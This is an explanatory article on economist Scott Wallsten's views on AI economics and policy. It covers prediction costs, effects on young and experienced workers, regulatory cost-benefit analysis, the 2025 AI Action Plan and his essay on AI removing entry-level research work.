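# Scott Wallsten on the economics of artificial intelligence and AI policy

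## Who Wallsten is and what he asked economists about AI, 2022 to 2024

Scott Wallsten is an economist and the president of the Technology Policy Institute (TPI), a Washington think tank that studies the economics of technology and its regulation. He worked on telecommunications before he took up artificial intelligence. Since 2022 he has interviewed economists about AI on TPI's podcast, advised the federal government on AI policy and written about AI's effect on jobs. In autumn 2026 he released a broadband subsidy study produced largely by AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction).

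He has a doctorate from Stanford and works on industrial organization, the study of how firms compete. The biography in his interview transcript *The Economics of AI* (Technology Policy Institute, 2024) lists earlier posts at the World Bank, the American Enterprise Institute and the President's Council of Economic Advisers. He was also economics director for the National Broadband Plan at the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications in the United States. He has kept writing about telecommunications, and the Technology Policy Institute's publications include *The Voluntary IP Service Transition Auction*, which he wrote with Gregory Rosston.

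The Technology Policy Institute (TPI) states in *Our Mission* that government should intervene in digital markets only when those markets fail and when the proposed remedy will "demonstrably improve society's well-being". The second condition is harder to meet because it requires evidence that the remedy will help.

The Technology Policy Institute (TPI) is a non-profit that takes tax-deductible contributions, according to its *Donate* page, and it thanks its donors on a supporters page. Some of its backing comes from companies that build AI and would be subject to federal rules on it. In August 2024, the Stanford economist Timothy Bresnahan told the audience at the Aspen Forum, which TPI has run since 2010, that Meta and Alphabet sponsored the conference (Technology Policy Institute, *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Their sponsorship is a reason to look hard at the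 evidence when Wallsten argues that a rule costs too much, though it doesn't show that anyone steered his conclusions.

### The economist's vocabulary

A few ideas recur in everything he has written on AI. One is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without a given policy. Suppose a county receives a broadband subsidy and employment there rises by 3 percent. Employment might have grown anyway. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so economists estimate it from a comparison group of similar counties that the subsidy did not reach. If employment in those counties rose by 2 percent, the best guess at the subsidy's effect is one percentage point, provided the counties were otherwise alike.

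Complements are things that people use together. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, gave Wallsten the example of golf. When clubs get cheaper, people buy more of them and want more balls, so balls become more valuable. A cheaper product has the opposite effect on its substitutes. Once spreadsheets could add, an accountant's skill at adding long columns mentally lost most of its value.

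The cost of a regulation includes both what firms spend to comply and the value of whatever the rule prevents. Agrawal's colleague and co-author Avi Goldfarb gave an example in the Technology Policy Institute's *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*. By September 2020 he and several colleagues had concluded that rapid COVID tests could let Canadian workplaces reopen. The tests were illegal there at first, and then legal only if a health professional took a swab from deep in the nose. The compliance cost would have been hiring nurses to take the swabs, and the other cost was the workplaces that stayed shut for the year or so it took to work through barriers that were mostly regulatory. Goldfarb did not estimate that second cost, or the value of what the rules may have protected while health officials were still learning how well the tests worked.

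### AI as cheaper prediction

Goldfarb recorded that interview on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two weeks before he, Agrawal and Joshua Gans published the book *Power and Prediction*. Agrawal came on the podcast, *Two Think Minimum*, in May 2024. Both men claim that modern AI is a fall in the cost of prediction, by which they mean using the information one has to fill in the information one lacks.

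When something gets cheaper, people use more of it. Banks already predicted which payments were fraudulent, and machine learning let them do it better. People also began to treat other problems, such as translation, as prediction problems. Translators used to learn rules and exceptions. Engineers instead trained a model on many professionally translated documents to predict what a new sentence would look like in Spanish. Agrawal described driving and medical imaging as prediction problems too, and a chatbot as a machine that predicts the next word.

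Cheap machine prediction then lowers the value of human prediction, its substitute, and raises the value of its complements, data and judgment. Agrawal used "judgment" to mean deciding what is worth predicting and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. For example, a model might give a card payment a 10 percent chance of being fraudulent. Deciding whether to block the payment also requires judging how much worse it is to let a theft through than to turn away an honest customer.

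Goldfarb's best evidence that prediction can be separated from decision was from Flint, Michigan, where lead had got into the drinking water. Two University of Michigan professors built a model to predict which houses had lead pipes, and about 80 percent of the pipes the city dug up using its predictions contained lead. Residents whose pipes had not been selected complained, politicians switched to digging street by street, and the rate fell to about 20 percent. After a lawsuit, a judge ordered the city to use the model again, and the rate rose to 70 percent. This made Goldfarb optimistic, because he thought that once a prediction is separate from the decision, everyone can see when the decision is bad.

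Wallsten was less sure. He pointed out that in Flint anyone could dig and check, but many settings have no such clear outcome, so somebody has to choose a threshold. He also thought that newcomers tend to succeed when incumbents do not see them coming, and that with AI everybody believed they saw the newcomers coming.

Wallsten questioned Agrawal about the line between prediction and judgment. Agrawal had a new paper that treated generating scientific hypotheses as prediction, done by listing the possible combinations of known facts and ranking them by their chance of success. To Wallsten this looked like a move into judgment and creativity, and he asked what inherent advantage humans have. Agrawal replied that machines had made "zero advance" in judgment, and that people still decide what to invent and how bad a mistake would be. His answer is consistent but close to true by definition.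 If every task a machine learns is then counted as prediction, judgment can keep gaining value while the amount of paid work left in it shrinks.

Wallsten had already run into a small practical limit of prediction when he asked a chatbot to write an op-ed based on one of his own papers. He described the result in the Technology Policy Institute's *Dr. Guy Ben-Ishai on the Economics of AI* (2023), recorded that June. The chatbot got the conclusions about right, but then produced the conventional wisdom that the paper was meant to refute. Ben-Ishai, Google's head of economic policy research, agreed that such models tend toward consensus and wondered what a model trained on Wallsten's own writing would do.

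### Who gains and who pays

The most careful evidence on workers came from Kristina McElheran, who studies technology and firms at the University of Toronto. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Kristina McElheran on The Effects of AI on Workers and Firms* (2023), she described a project with Erling Barth, James Davis and Richard Freeman that matched firms' large software investments to detailed records of their workers' wages. The model controlled for differences between industries, firms and individual workers' spells in a job. Firms shared the gains from automation with their staff, but mid-career workers got the most. Older workers fell behind other workers and left more often. Young workers also seemed to lose at first, but the disadvantage disappeared once the team accounted for the different jobs and firms that young people go into.

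McElheran inferred that experience inside a firm complements new software, and that young workers have not yet had time to acquire it. The investments were in software generally, and were made well before chatbots. Wallsten asked where the older workers went, but the data did not show this for certain. He added that even with retraining, someone near the end of a career has few years left to earn back the investment.

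When a change benefits society but hurts some people, economists usually recommend compensating the losers out of the gains. Wallsten called this Economics 101 and added that "we never get to the 102 of actually how to do it". He raised the possibility of earlier retirement, paid for by higher productivity. McElheran disliked the idea of making people "comfortable but irrelevant", and Wallsten called that a great answer. In June he raised the issue again with Ben-Ishai. He noted that the federal program for workers who lose out from trade spends less than a billion dollars a year, but he was not confident anyone would know what to do with more.

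Agrawal used taxis as an example. London cab drivers study for three years to learn the city's streets, and a visitor with a navigation app can now match them. He estimated that there were about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers before Uber, and that three to four million people drove for Uber in 2024. More people can do the job, and the pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers narrows. Goldfarb had cited a study in which a tool that predicts where passengers will be cut the gap between mediocre and top taxi drivers by 14 percent. Wallsten accepted that society benefited overall, but he kept returning to the smaller, well-defined group of drivers whose knowledge had lost its value. Agrawal agreed that this kind of tradeoff would recur throughout the economy. He also said that he saw no consensus on jobs, even among specialists.

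Ben-Ishai was the most hopeful of the four. He said studies kept finding large productivity gains when people worked with AI, and he recalled that banks employed more tellers after cash machines arrived, because they opened more branches. That increase alone doesn't show how many tellers banks would have employed without the machines. Wallsten had raised much the same objection to Goldfarb's claim that software had displaced the people who typed up radiologists' dictation. Wallsten wondered whether they had moved to other jobs, since he believed hospitals had been hiring many more medical scribes over the same years. Goldfarb conceded that he had not looked up the numbers.

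### Should anyone regulate it?

All three guests who directly addressed regulation wanted some. Goldfarb compared AI to the elevator, which frightened people until inspections made it ordinary. Wallsten, "just to play extreme libertarian", asked Ben-Ishai why AI needs rules when any tool can do harm. Ben-Ishai mentioned misuse but mostly listed things to promote, such as turning research into products and getting AI into small businesses. Wallsten thought policymakers seemed to care more about restraining AI than about using it well. He also asked whether policy might have gone better if AI had arrived slowly enough for them to learn, but said "it's a counterfactual, we'll never know".

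Agrawal made the most concrete proposal, an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each regulated industry that adopts AI. Drugs, like AI models, work on most people and harm a few for reasons that nobody fully understands, and the FDA approves them when tests show that the benefits outweigh the harm. By his account, the drug industry was weak before the agency existed because buyers could not tell real medicine from fake, and investment grew rapidly afterwards.

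To Wallsten this sounded like "an enormous bureaucracy". He said government already has to weigh the costs and benefits of its own rules, and does it badly or not at all. Agrawal helps run the Creative Destruction Lab, a program for science-based startups, and Wallsten asked whether he would tell those companies to wait for an agency's approval. Agrawal said many would love it, because unclear rules frighten investors. Wallsten suggested a milder version, in which existing law applies to an AI system just as it does to a person. Agrawal wanted to go further and put every system through a battery of simulated tests, repeated after each update. He exempted areas that society had never regulated, such as customer service. Neither man had evidence on how long approvals would take, and much of the disagreement depends on that. Wallsten did not take up the idea, and he set out his own position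 on AI rules from November 2024.

Wallsten had agreed more with McElheran, who proposed that government try several ways of retraining and compensating workers, collect data, and build policy on what worked. He called this "music to my ears," but added a politician's objection: "You can't cut a ribbon on an experiment."

### Why the statistics lag

Both Toronto authors expected AI's large effects to take time, and Goldfarb used the history of electricity to explain why. Electricity's promise was clear in the 1880s, but the typical American factory did not have it until the 1920s. Early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and left the machines crowded around it. Goldfarb calls this a point solution, and it saved a little money. The big gains came from a system solution, when owners realized that machines no longer had to be near the power source and redesigned the whole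 factory floor. Goldfarb hoped that knowing this history might make the wait for AI much shorter than 40 years.

McElheran told Wallsten that AT&T took about 80 years to automate telephone switching. She had also helped the Census Bureau ask about 800,000 firms about their technology in 2017, and fewer than 10 percent used any given kind of AI.

Wallsten moderated a panel on AI in Aspen on August 19, 2024. He opened with a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add $4.4 trillion to the world economy and joked that when consultants start talking in trillions, it may be time to bet against whatever they are selling. Still, he said, there was "undeniably something real here". He thought generative AI looked like a general-purpose technology, one that many industries build on over decades, if anyone can recognize one early. A year before, he had asked Ben-Ishai whether the near-unanimous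 agreement on that point had come too fast.

Bresnahan described AI use at the time as extremely deep and extremely narrow. A couple of dozen companies had impressive commercial applications, but only about 6 percent of American firms had an AI application that management knew of. In the rest, somebody was perhaps experimenting with a chatbot. Carol Corrado, a productivity economist at the Conference Board, a business research group, cited a July 2023 survey in which about 60 percent of office workers had tried generative AI at work. Most reported that it made them more productive. She did not expect this to show up in the productivity statistics. She thought it should appear first in wages, and that a gain as large as the computer's would come only when firms built the technology into production or redesigned production around it.

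Bresnahan attributed the delay to the difficulty of copying AI applications. An innovation spreads fast when competitors can imitate it at almost no cost. They can easily copy AI software, but a firm's application also depends on its own data, which each rival must gather for itself. Bresnahan gave the example of a Siemens factory system that at first only advised a worker to turn a dial. The company compared the advice with what the worker did, and let the machine turn the dial itself once the advice had proved right 99.9 percent of the time. That took years for one dial and would take, Bresnahan said, "in the aggregate, decades."

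The other two panelists saw faster change in some areas. Jeff Prince of Indiana University, a university fellow at the Technology Policy Institute according to its *Meet the team behind TPI*, had just edited a journal issue on AI. He reported solid gains in particular jobs, such as customer support, and mixed results for the economy as a whole. Michael Rosenbaum, whose company Arena Analytics sells hiring predictions, said that closing a sale had taken him eight months in 2022 but had averaged 64 days since late 2023. Bresnahan was delighted and wished there were another 200 companies like it.

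## His advice on AI policy and the costs of regulation, November 2024 to July 2025

Three weeks after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Wallsten and two TPI colleagues, Sarah Oh Lam and Thomas Lenard, published *Tech Policy Recommendations for the Next Administration* (2024). The seven-page paper covered topics from antitrust to satellite broadband, with less than a page on AI, under the heading "Build Evidence Base Before Regulating".

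They made three recommendations on AI. Governments should track its benefits as well as bias and other harms they can identify. Governments should not base rules on the precautionary principle, restricting a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm, because such rules can block useful products. And governments should use AI themselves, to save money and learn how it works, with clear limits on surveillance. Elsewhere they asked antitrust enforcers not to slow AI down and wanted online platforms to stay free to use it to moderate content.

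Wallsten and his co-authors want evidence of harm before a rule is adopted, but they offer no estimate for their own claim that early rules stifle innovation. This uneven burden of proof makes sense if adopting a bad rule is harder to correct than adopting one too late. Wallsten seems to think so, since he called a later essay *Why Policy Experiments Never End: Constituencies Form Faster Than Evidence*. But the 2024 document also recommends expiry dates and regular evaluations for industrial subsidies, and the same measures could be used to stop an AI rule from outliving its purpose.

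On regulation in general, they wanted Congress or the president to extend mandatory cost-benefit analysis to independent agencies, which were then exempt, unlike the rest of the executive branch. Trump ended that exemption by executive order in February 2025. They also wanted analysts to ask first whether a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and separately who gains and who loses. Analysts would correct for an agency's temptation to make the rules it favors look better, use methods that others can reproduce, and collect data on the effects of past rules.

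Wallsten and his two coauthors would compare each rule with the status quo. That baseline is reasonable for a settled industry, but AI products change every few months, so a rule should be compared with what would have happened without it. For example, a developer might start testing its models next year because customers insist on it. If a rule then requires the same tests, neither their cost nor their benefit in preventing harm is due to the rule. The coauthors don't explain how to estimate what would have happened without a rule for AI. They also don't name anyone to collect the data or say how to value a product that a rule kept off the market.

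### Trying to measure something

On February 3, 2025, Wallsten and Nathaniel Lovin, another colleague at the Technology Policy Institute, published *Getting Real About Artificial Intelligence at CES*. They collected the descriptions that 4,648 exhibitors had written for CES, the consumer electronics trade show. Of these exhibitors, 1,341 claimed to use AI, including 47 percent of startups and 21 percent of other firms. Wallsten and Lovin used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the claims into real uses, marketing hype and cases in between.

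About a quarter looked real, and 45 percent were too vague to classify. Among startups, 28 percent looked real and 25 percent looked like hype, compared with 18 percent and 38 percent among other firms.

Wallsten and Lovin warned that an exhibitor's description may not match its product. The labels are also a problem because the example of hype they gave GPT-4o, a scanner that recognizes food and reports its nutritional content, is a fairly specific use of AI. GPT-4o also put a company with 50 years in high-performance computing in the middle category, partly because its blurb did not mention AI. The exercise mostly measures how concretely companies write about themselves. Wallsten and Lovin reported no comparison with human ratings, but they printed their code and prompt, so anyone can repeat the exercise. They drew no policy recommendation from it.

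### Small firms and missing data

Two days after that post, Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lenard interviewed Matt Perault, the head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025), Perault argued that complying with AI rules is harder for small companies than for large ones. He had recently asked one company's lawyer how big the legal team was, and the lawyer said it had no other members.

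The argument depends on fixed costs. If a law requires an impact assessment that costs any developer $200,000, a startup with sales of $2 million spends 10 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with sales of $100 billion spends 0.0002 percent. On the Lawfare podcast, Perault said that assessing how people might misuse a product long after its release takes a sizable team, or the money to hire one. Fruits, Sperry and Stout (2025), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, also treated fixed compliance costs as a barrier for small firms.

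Perault gave TPI no figures, and his employer profits when startups face fewer rules. The argument still holds for costs that don't grow with firm size. It is weaker against a law that exempts small developers or covers only the most expensive models.

Perault wanted government to regulate harmful uses of AI but not the development of models. He said that fraud, civil rights and antitrust laws have no exception for AI, so lawmakers should give enforcers the staff and technical knowledge to apply them, and fill any gaps narrowly. His approach resembles the milder alternative Wallsten had offered Agrawal nine months earlier.

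Wallsten then said that states were already passing different AI laws, which amounts to an unplanned experiment, and asked what researchers should look at to compare the effects. His own advice depends on the answer. Perault said he didn't have a good one. He would like every law to include some way of tracking its results, but he suspected that politicians lose interest once a bill passes. Wallsten agreed that there is often little incentive to collect the data, and said he usually has to find proxies.

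Wallsten then asked whether a firm like Andreessen Horowitz would itself study the effects of rules. Perault replied that the firm would be more effective if it could gather evidence "to support the ideas we have". That is a candid description of advocacy, and it explains why Wallsten's program needs someone else to measure those effects.

Even good data from the states would be hard to use. If a developer sells one product nationwide, a strict law in California may change what the developer sells in Texas. Texas then no longer works as a comparison group, and a study comparing the two states would understate the law's effect, good or bad.

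### What one cost estimate contains

The California Privacy Protection Agency had to estimate the cost of a rule of this kind when it drafted requirements for businesses that use automated systems in important decisions, such as hiring. In 2025 it narrowed the draft, and its estimate of businesses' first-year compliance costs fell from $834 million to $143 million. It expected that about 90 percent of the businesses covered by the first draft would not be covered by the second.

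An estimate like this multiplies the number of businesses covered by the cost to each. The first number depends on a legal definition, and a change in that definition removed more than four-fifths of the total. The second depends on guesses about how many hours lawyers and engineers will need, and how much of that work they would have done anyway.

Compliance spending also leaves out the loss from hiring tools that firms abandon or never build, which may be larger than the spending itself. It also omits any gains to job applicants from the rule. Neither figure can therefore show whether the rule's benefits exceed its costs.

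### The economic case for rules

A standard economic argument for regulation is that a developer keeps the profit from releasing a model while other people bear some of the harm, so without regulation the developer will release models that are bad for society overall. João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles formally modeled this problem in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), for cases where nobody knows beforehand how much harm an algorithm will do. They found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing achieves the best outcome for society. When testing is cheap, however, mandatory testing combined with liability for harm comes close, even if developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause.

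A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the combination matters. An algorithm will earn its developer $10 million. It has a 10 percent chance of doing $200 million of damage to other people, so the expected damage is $20 million. A $1 million test would reveal whether the algorithm is harmful.

- With no rules, the developer releases it, and society loses $10 million on average.
- If a regulator must decide without a test, it refuses, and society gives up an algorithm that is probably harmless.
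- If the law requires a test and nothing more, the developer runs it and releases the algorithm whatever the result.
- If the developer is liable but has only $15 million to lose, skipping the test is still the better bet. Its expected profit is $8.5 million without the test, against $8 million if it tests and releases only a harmless algorithm.
- If the law requires the test and also makes the developer liable, a developer that finds harm would earn $10 million and lose $15 million, so it holds the algorithm back. Society gains $8 million on average.

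In the model of Guerreiro and his co-authors, a good policy combines liability with testing. In their argument, Wallsten and Agrawal each offered one of the two: Wallsten suggested that existing law should apply to AI, which would provide liability, and Agrawal proposed a battery of simulated tests.

Their result is theoretical, and it doesn't show that any actual AI rule is worth its cost. It holds only if tests are cheap and detect the harm, and if courts can trace the damage to a developer. Wallsten's demand for measurement is useful here, because researchers can measure a test's price and accuracy before a law takes effect. But the model undercuts the advice to wait for demonstrated problems, because the developer in the example does the most damage before anyone has evidence against the algorithm.

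### Harms that nobody has seen

Wallsten's approach works best on harms that are frequent and small. If a hiring system turns down qualified older applicants, researchers can compare thousands of its decisions with those of firms that don't use it. They can repeat the comparison after a rule takes effect and weigh any improvement against the rule's cost.

Rare disasters don't leave enough data for this. For example, an accident that happened once in 50 years on average and cost $1 trillion would have an expected loss of $20 billion a year, but there would be an 82 percent chance of seeing none in ten years. A government that waited a decade for evidence would most likely see no accident and learn almost nothing about whether the danger was real. The problem is worse with AI, because the models at the end of the decade would differ from those at the start.

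*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a broader view of evidence that includes modeling, simulations and historical analysis. A laboratory test showing that a model helps with a dangerous task would count, even if nobody had yet used the model that way. Wallsten and his co-authors did not say whether such a test demonstrates a problem or only a hypothetical risk. If it demonstrates a problem, their principle allows governments to regulate the most capable models before an accident; otherwise, governments must wait for one. Their case against acting on theory alone still has some force, since anyone can imagine a disaster large enough to justify any rule.

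### The Action Plan and the science budget

On March 14, 2025, Wallsten, Oh Lam and Lovin filed comments in a public consultation by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing an AI Action Plan. The Technology Policy Institute's list of testimony and filings also includes an appearance by Wallsten before a House committee, but on rural broadband.

The government had asked which actions would sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses. No source shows that TPI's response influenced the resulting plan, and an administration that framed the question this way was already likely to favor light regulation.

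The administration published the plan on July 23. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) lists its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and global influence. The plan was close to Wallsten's views on regulation but further from them on industrial policy. He and his co-authors had told the government to support basic science and not pick winners, while the National Taxpayers Union's *The New U.S. AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity* describes a plan that leans more toward industrial strategy than regulatory design.

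Wallsten answered a week later in the Technology Policy Institute's *Want AI Leadership?*. He wrote that technology companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI in 2025, so it was unclear why the government needed to add more. Meanwhile, the White House and the House of Representatives proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by 55 percent and the National Institutes of Health's by 37 percent. He thought this was backward and that public money should go to research with broad benefits and no obvious commercial payoff, because companies will not fund it.

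The figures support his argument. The Association of American Universities puts the science foundation's budget at $9 billion a year, so the proposed cut was about $5 billion, less than 2 percent of what the companies planned to spend on AI.

His other evidence was historical. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, goes back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments on animals. Paul Werbos was studying complex systems at Harvard with military research funding when he worked out a way for neural networks to learn from their errors. These cases show that useful ideas can come from unexpected fields, but not how much a dollar of basic research returns, since Wallsten picked them knowing how they turned out. By the standard he applies to regulation, he would also need to count the projects that led nowhere and ask whether someone else would have made the same discoveries.

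He also criticized new visa restrictions and scrutiny of foreign scholars, noting that well over a third of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes at American institutions since 2000 were born abroad. In the 2024 recommendations, Wallsten and his co-authors had already called for many more H-1B visas, which admit skilled workers. They wrote that the annual cap of 85,000 provides visas to only about 20 percent of 442,043 approved applicants. That figure is misleading because roughly 310,000 of those approvals were for people continuing in H-1B jobs, whom the cap generally does not restrict.

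### Federal policy since the plan

In September 2025 the same White House office asked the public which AI regulations to reform. The request could have begun the data collection Wallsten wanted, but a call for comments mostly attracts people with a stake in the answer. Richards (2025), replying for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, cited a think tank's report on the economic impact of Colorado's AI law.

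By March 2026 the White House had a legislative framework, in which it asked Congress for laws on child safety, AI-enabled fraud and several other subjects, and left states some authority over them. But according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump's AI Plan*, the administration wanted to keep both the states and the federal government from regulating the development of the most advanced models.

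In the Technology Policy Institute's *The Administration Is Already Governing AI Development*, Wallsten objected that officials were making decisions about frontier AI without the tools to judge them. He wrote that nobody could say which risks competition handles better than government, or when an intervention backfires. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, which the institute published the same month, he argued that the analytical foundations for governing AI "do not yet exist", and that even "AI safety" has no agreed meaning. He proposed a research institution, independent of government agencies and AI companies, to build those foundations.

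In 2024 Wallsten told governments to gather evidence before acting, but did not say who would gather it. By 2026 he had suggested who could do this, and he accepted that decisions would be made before the research was finished.

Events that summer supported his diagnosis. In *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, Bailey (2026) recounted how Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a more restricted consumer version, Fable 5, in early June. Both could find software vulnerabilities with little prompting. Days later, the administration ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Bailey complained in July that the government had no reliable way to measure the risk and no agreed process for acting on it.

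## His argument about experts and beginners at work, May 2025 to May 2026

Wallsten opened *Preserving the Bottom Rung*, a Technology Policy Institute essay of May 21, 2025, with a story about cleaning data. In the summer of 2024 he had asked Anthropic's AI model Claude to clean some data and answer a few questions about them. The results looked off, so he asked whether Claude had trimmed the stray spaces before and after entries. It hadn't. Claude removed them, ran the analysis again and got it right.

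Stray spaces matter because software compares text character by character. If one file lists a subsidy for "Travis County" and another lists the population of "Travis County" with a space at the end, a program will fail to match them and may drop the county without warning. An assistant who loses a few counties this way learns to count the rows before and after joining two files. Wallsten wrote that he knew what to ask because he had spent decades making similar mistakes.

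As a doctoral student, Wallsten spent months at a time preparing raw data by hand, and he later hired research assistants to do the same. Many of them went on to become professors, managers or venture capitalists, and to train others. By 2025 he no longer needed assistants, because AI could clean data, write code, test hypotheses and write a literature review in minutes. He described the loss of this entry-level work as "breaking the bottom rung", a phrase that Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive, had used in the New York Times, and admitted that he was contributing to it.

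His evidence is his own career and those of people he hired, and it has no comparison group. People who get research jobs with an economist are usually able and ambitious already, and some would have become professors without cleaning any data. It is also hard to tell how much they learned from the tedious work and how much from having an experienced economist explain their mistakes.

### Who pays for lost training

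Wallsten described his choice as a simple cost-benefit analysis. His think tank is small and short of cash, so it gains a lot from AI now. The costs come later and fall on society, and he wrote that it would be "irrational for me to behave otherwise".

In an invented example, a research assistant costs a think tank $60,000 a year and could earn the same in a job that teaches nothing. AI does the same research work for $1,000. A year of practice would add $100,000 to the value of the assistant's later work, but by then the assistant will have moved to another employer. The think tank therefore compares only $60,000 with $1,000 and picks AI. Society saves $59,000 but loses $100,000 of future expertise, a net loss of $41,000.

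Economists' standard reply, which goes back to Gary Becker, is that workers can pay for training they will take to another employer by accepting lower wages while they learn. If the assistant would eventually collect $70,000 of that $100,000 in higher pay, working for $1,000 would still leave the assistant $11,000 ahead. But few people can live on $1,000 a year, so Wallsten's conclusion holds best for beginners without savings or rich parents, and they bear much of the cost he assigns to society.

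The $100,000 matters most, and Wallsten didn't estimate it. If a year of data cleaning added only $30,000 to the value of an assistant's later work, replacing the assistant would benefit society as well as the think tank. The value of that experience also depends on how long AI's work needs checking by someone who has done the same work. A second program can look for stray spaces, but it is harder to automate the judgment that two groups of counties were never comparable.

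Zhang (2026), in *The Broken Job Ladder*, turned the same argument into a formal model. Each firm has a fixed amount of routine work, which junior staff or a machine can do. Before AI, firms needed juniors for that work, and the juniors acquired judgment along the way at no extra cost. Once the machine becomes cheaper, a junior costs more than the work is worth, and the difference is in effect the price of training. Firms then hire too few juniors, because competitors can poach them once trained and managers care too much about the short term. Zhang assumes that only juniors who have done routine work under supervision can become experts. Wallsten's essay makes much the same assumption, so the model cannot confirm it.

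This could also slow growth across the whole economy. According to AEI's *Learning by Doing*, the economist Enrique Ide calculates that automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would reduce long-run American growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and that automating 30 percent would reduce it by more than 0.3 points. If growth were 0.3 points slower for 30 years, output would be about 9 percent lower than otherwise. Ide's estimates also come from a model, not from data on workers who missed their training.

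### The remedies in the essay

Wallsten ruled out slowing AI down. He thought it made no sense to do worse research now out of concern for the quality of research later. He also expected people to pick up many new skills on their own, as the first prompt engineers did, but he considered that separate from his question of how people would get enough experience to examine AI's output critically.

He wrote that he did not know the answer, but he offered several tentative ones. Junior jobs might change so that beginners work with AI and use new tools to assemble and check data. Schools could teach more logic and critical thinking, though he thought this would be at most part of the solution. He put more weight on new learning experiences that would give beginners the insights he had gained through tedious work. These included apprenticeships, "digital or otherwise", that teach skepticism. He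 added that older researchers should accept that theirs isn't the only path. He also allowed that his whole argument might be backwards, and that younger researchers would invent kinds of analysis that his generation was too busy worrying about trailing spaces to imagine.

None of these ideas includes a source of funding, which is a large gap given the argument that employers won't pay. The textbook remedy is a subsidy. Two months later Wallsten argued that government should fund basic research because companies will not, and the same reasoning would cover training that employers have stopped providing. In October 2026 he also warned against cutting investment in researchers. Zhang offers a more specific proposal. In Zhang's model, the usual corrections aimed at firms fail when managers are short-sighted, so universities would run short residencies that give firms something useful immediately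 while students practice judgment.

A cheap way to start would be to give some new assistants the raw data and others an AI model, and later ask both groups to find errors planted in a finished analysis. Wallsten praised this kind of policy experiment when McElheran proposed it in 2023, but he doesn't suggest one in the essay.

### The retirement planner

In a May 2026 Wall Street Journal article, Wallsten described using AI to make a retirement-planning application in a week. He summarized the point that October in *What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI* (2026), explaining that someone who knows what software should do normally has to hire a programmer to write it, and that AI had removed that costly step. In his words, AI "complemented the expert and substituted for the intermediary".

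Whether AI replaced a programmer here depends on whether he would otherwise have hired one. If the application was worth $5,000 to him and a programmer would have charged $50,000, he would not have, and AI created a product without taking anyone's work. The research assistants are a stronger case of substitution because he had been hiring them.

The essay and the article describe two effects of the same technology. Claude made Wallsten more productive because he could tell when its results were wrong, and it did the work he would once have given a beginner. Unlike most programmers who write software for economists, research assistants are often training to be economists themselves. When AI replaces these assistants, it makes current experts more valuable but reduces the supply of future experts.

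This is the opposite of the taxi example that Agrawal gave him in 2024, in which a navigation app let a visitor match a London cab driver, and the expert lost out. A visitor can follow the app without knowing the city, but Wallsten could not have relied on Claude's first answer without knowing data. AI seems to help experts more when the user has to catch its mistakes, and beginners more when its answers are good enough to follow. If models become reliable enough, research could become work where AI helps beginners more, and Wallsten's experience would lose value as the cab driver's did.

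### What has happened to young workers

The most detailed American evidence comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups therefore fell about 19 percent relative to the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there were no widespread losses in total employment.

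The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving, which fits Wallsten's account of needing no new assistants rather than firing anyone. The paper also uses records of what people ask Claude to do to separate occupations where AI mostly automates tasks from those where it mostly helps a worker. Employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points less for each standard deviation of extra automation. Employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster where more of the AI use helped workers. These results are close to his claim that AI complements experts and substitutes for beginners, although they compare occupations and he was describing a single office.

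The authors call their results descriptive, with good reason. In firms they could follow back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew 18 points less than in the least exposed fifth. Accounting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut this gap to 9 points. The job market may have been worse for graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be best at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also diverged before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

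Hiring in France shows a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, which the Banque de France published on October 8, 2026, found that since late 2022 permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Contract terminations fell too, and firms that reported intensive use of AI did not differ significantly from others in total employment. When fewer people leave their jobs, there are fewer openings, and young people depend on openings the most. So part of the fall may come from a slow job market rather than from AI doing juniors' work.

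Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence that AI had raised recent graduates' unemployment. They used the monthly American household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates are looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but that broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either.

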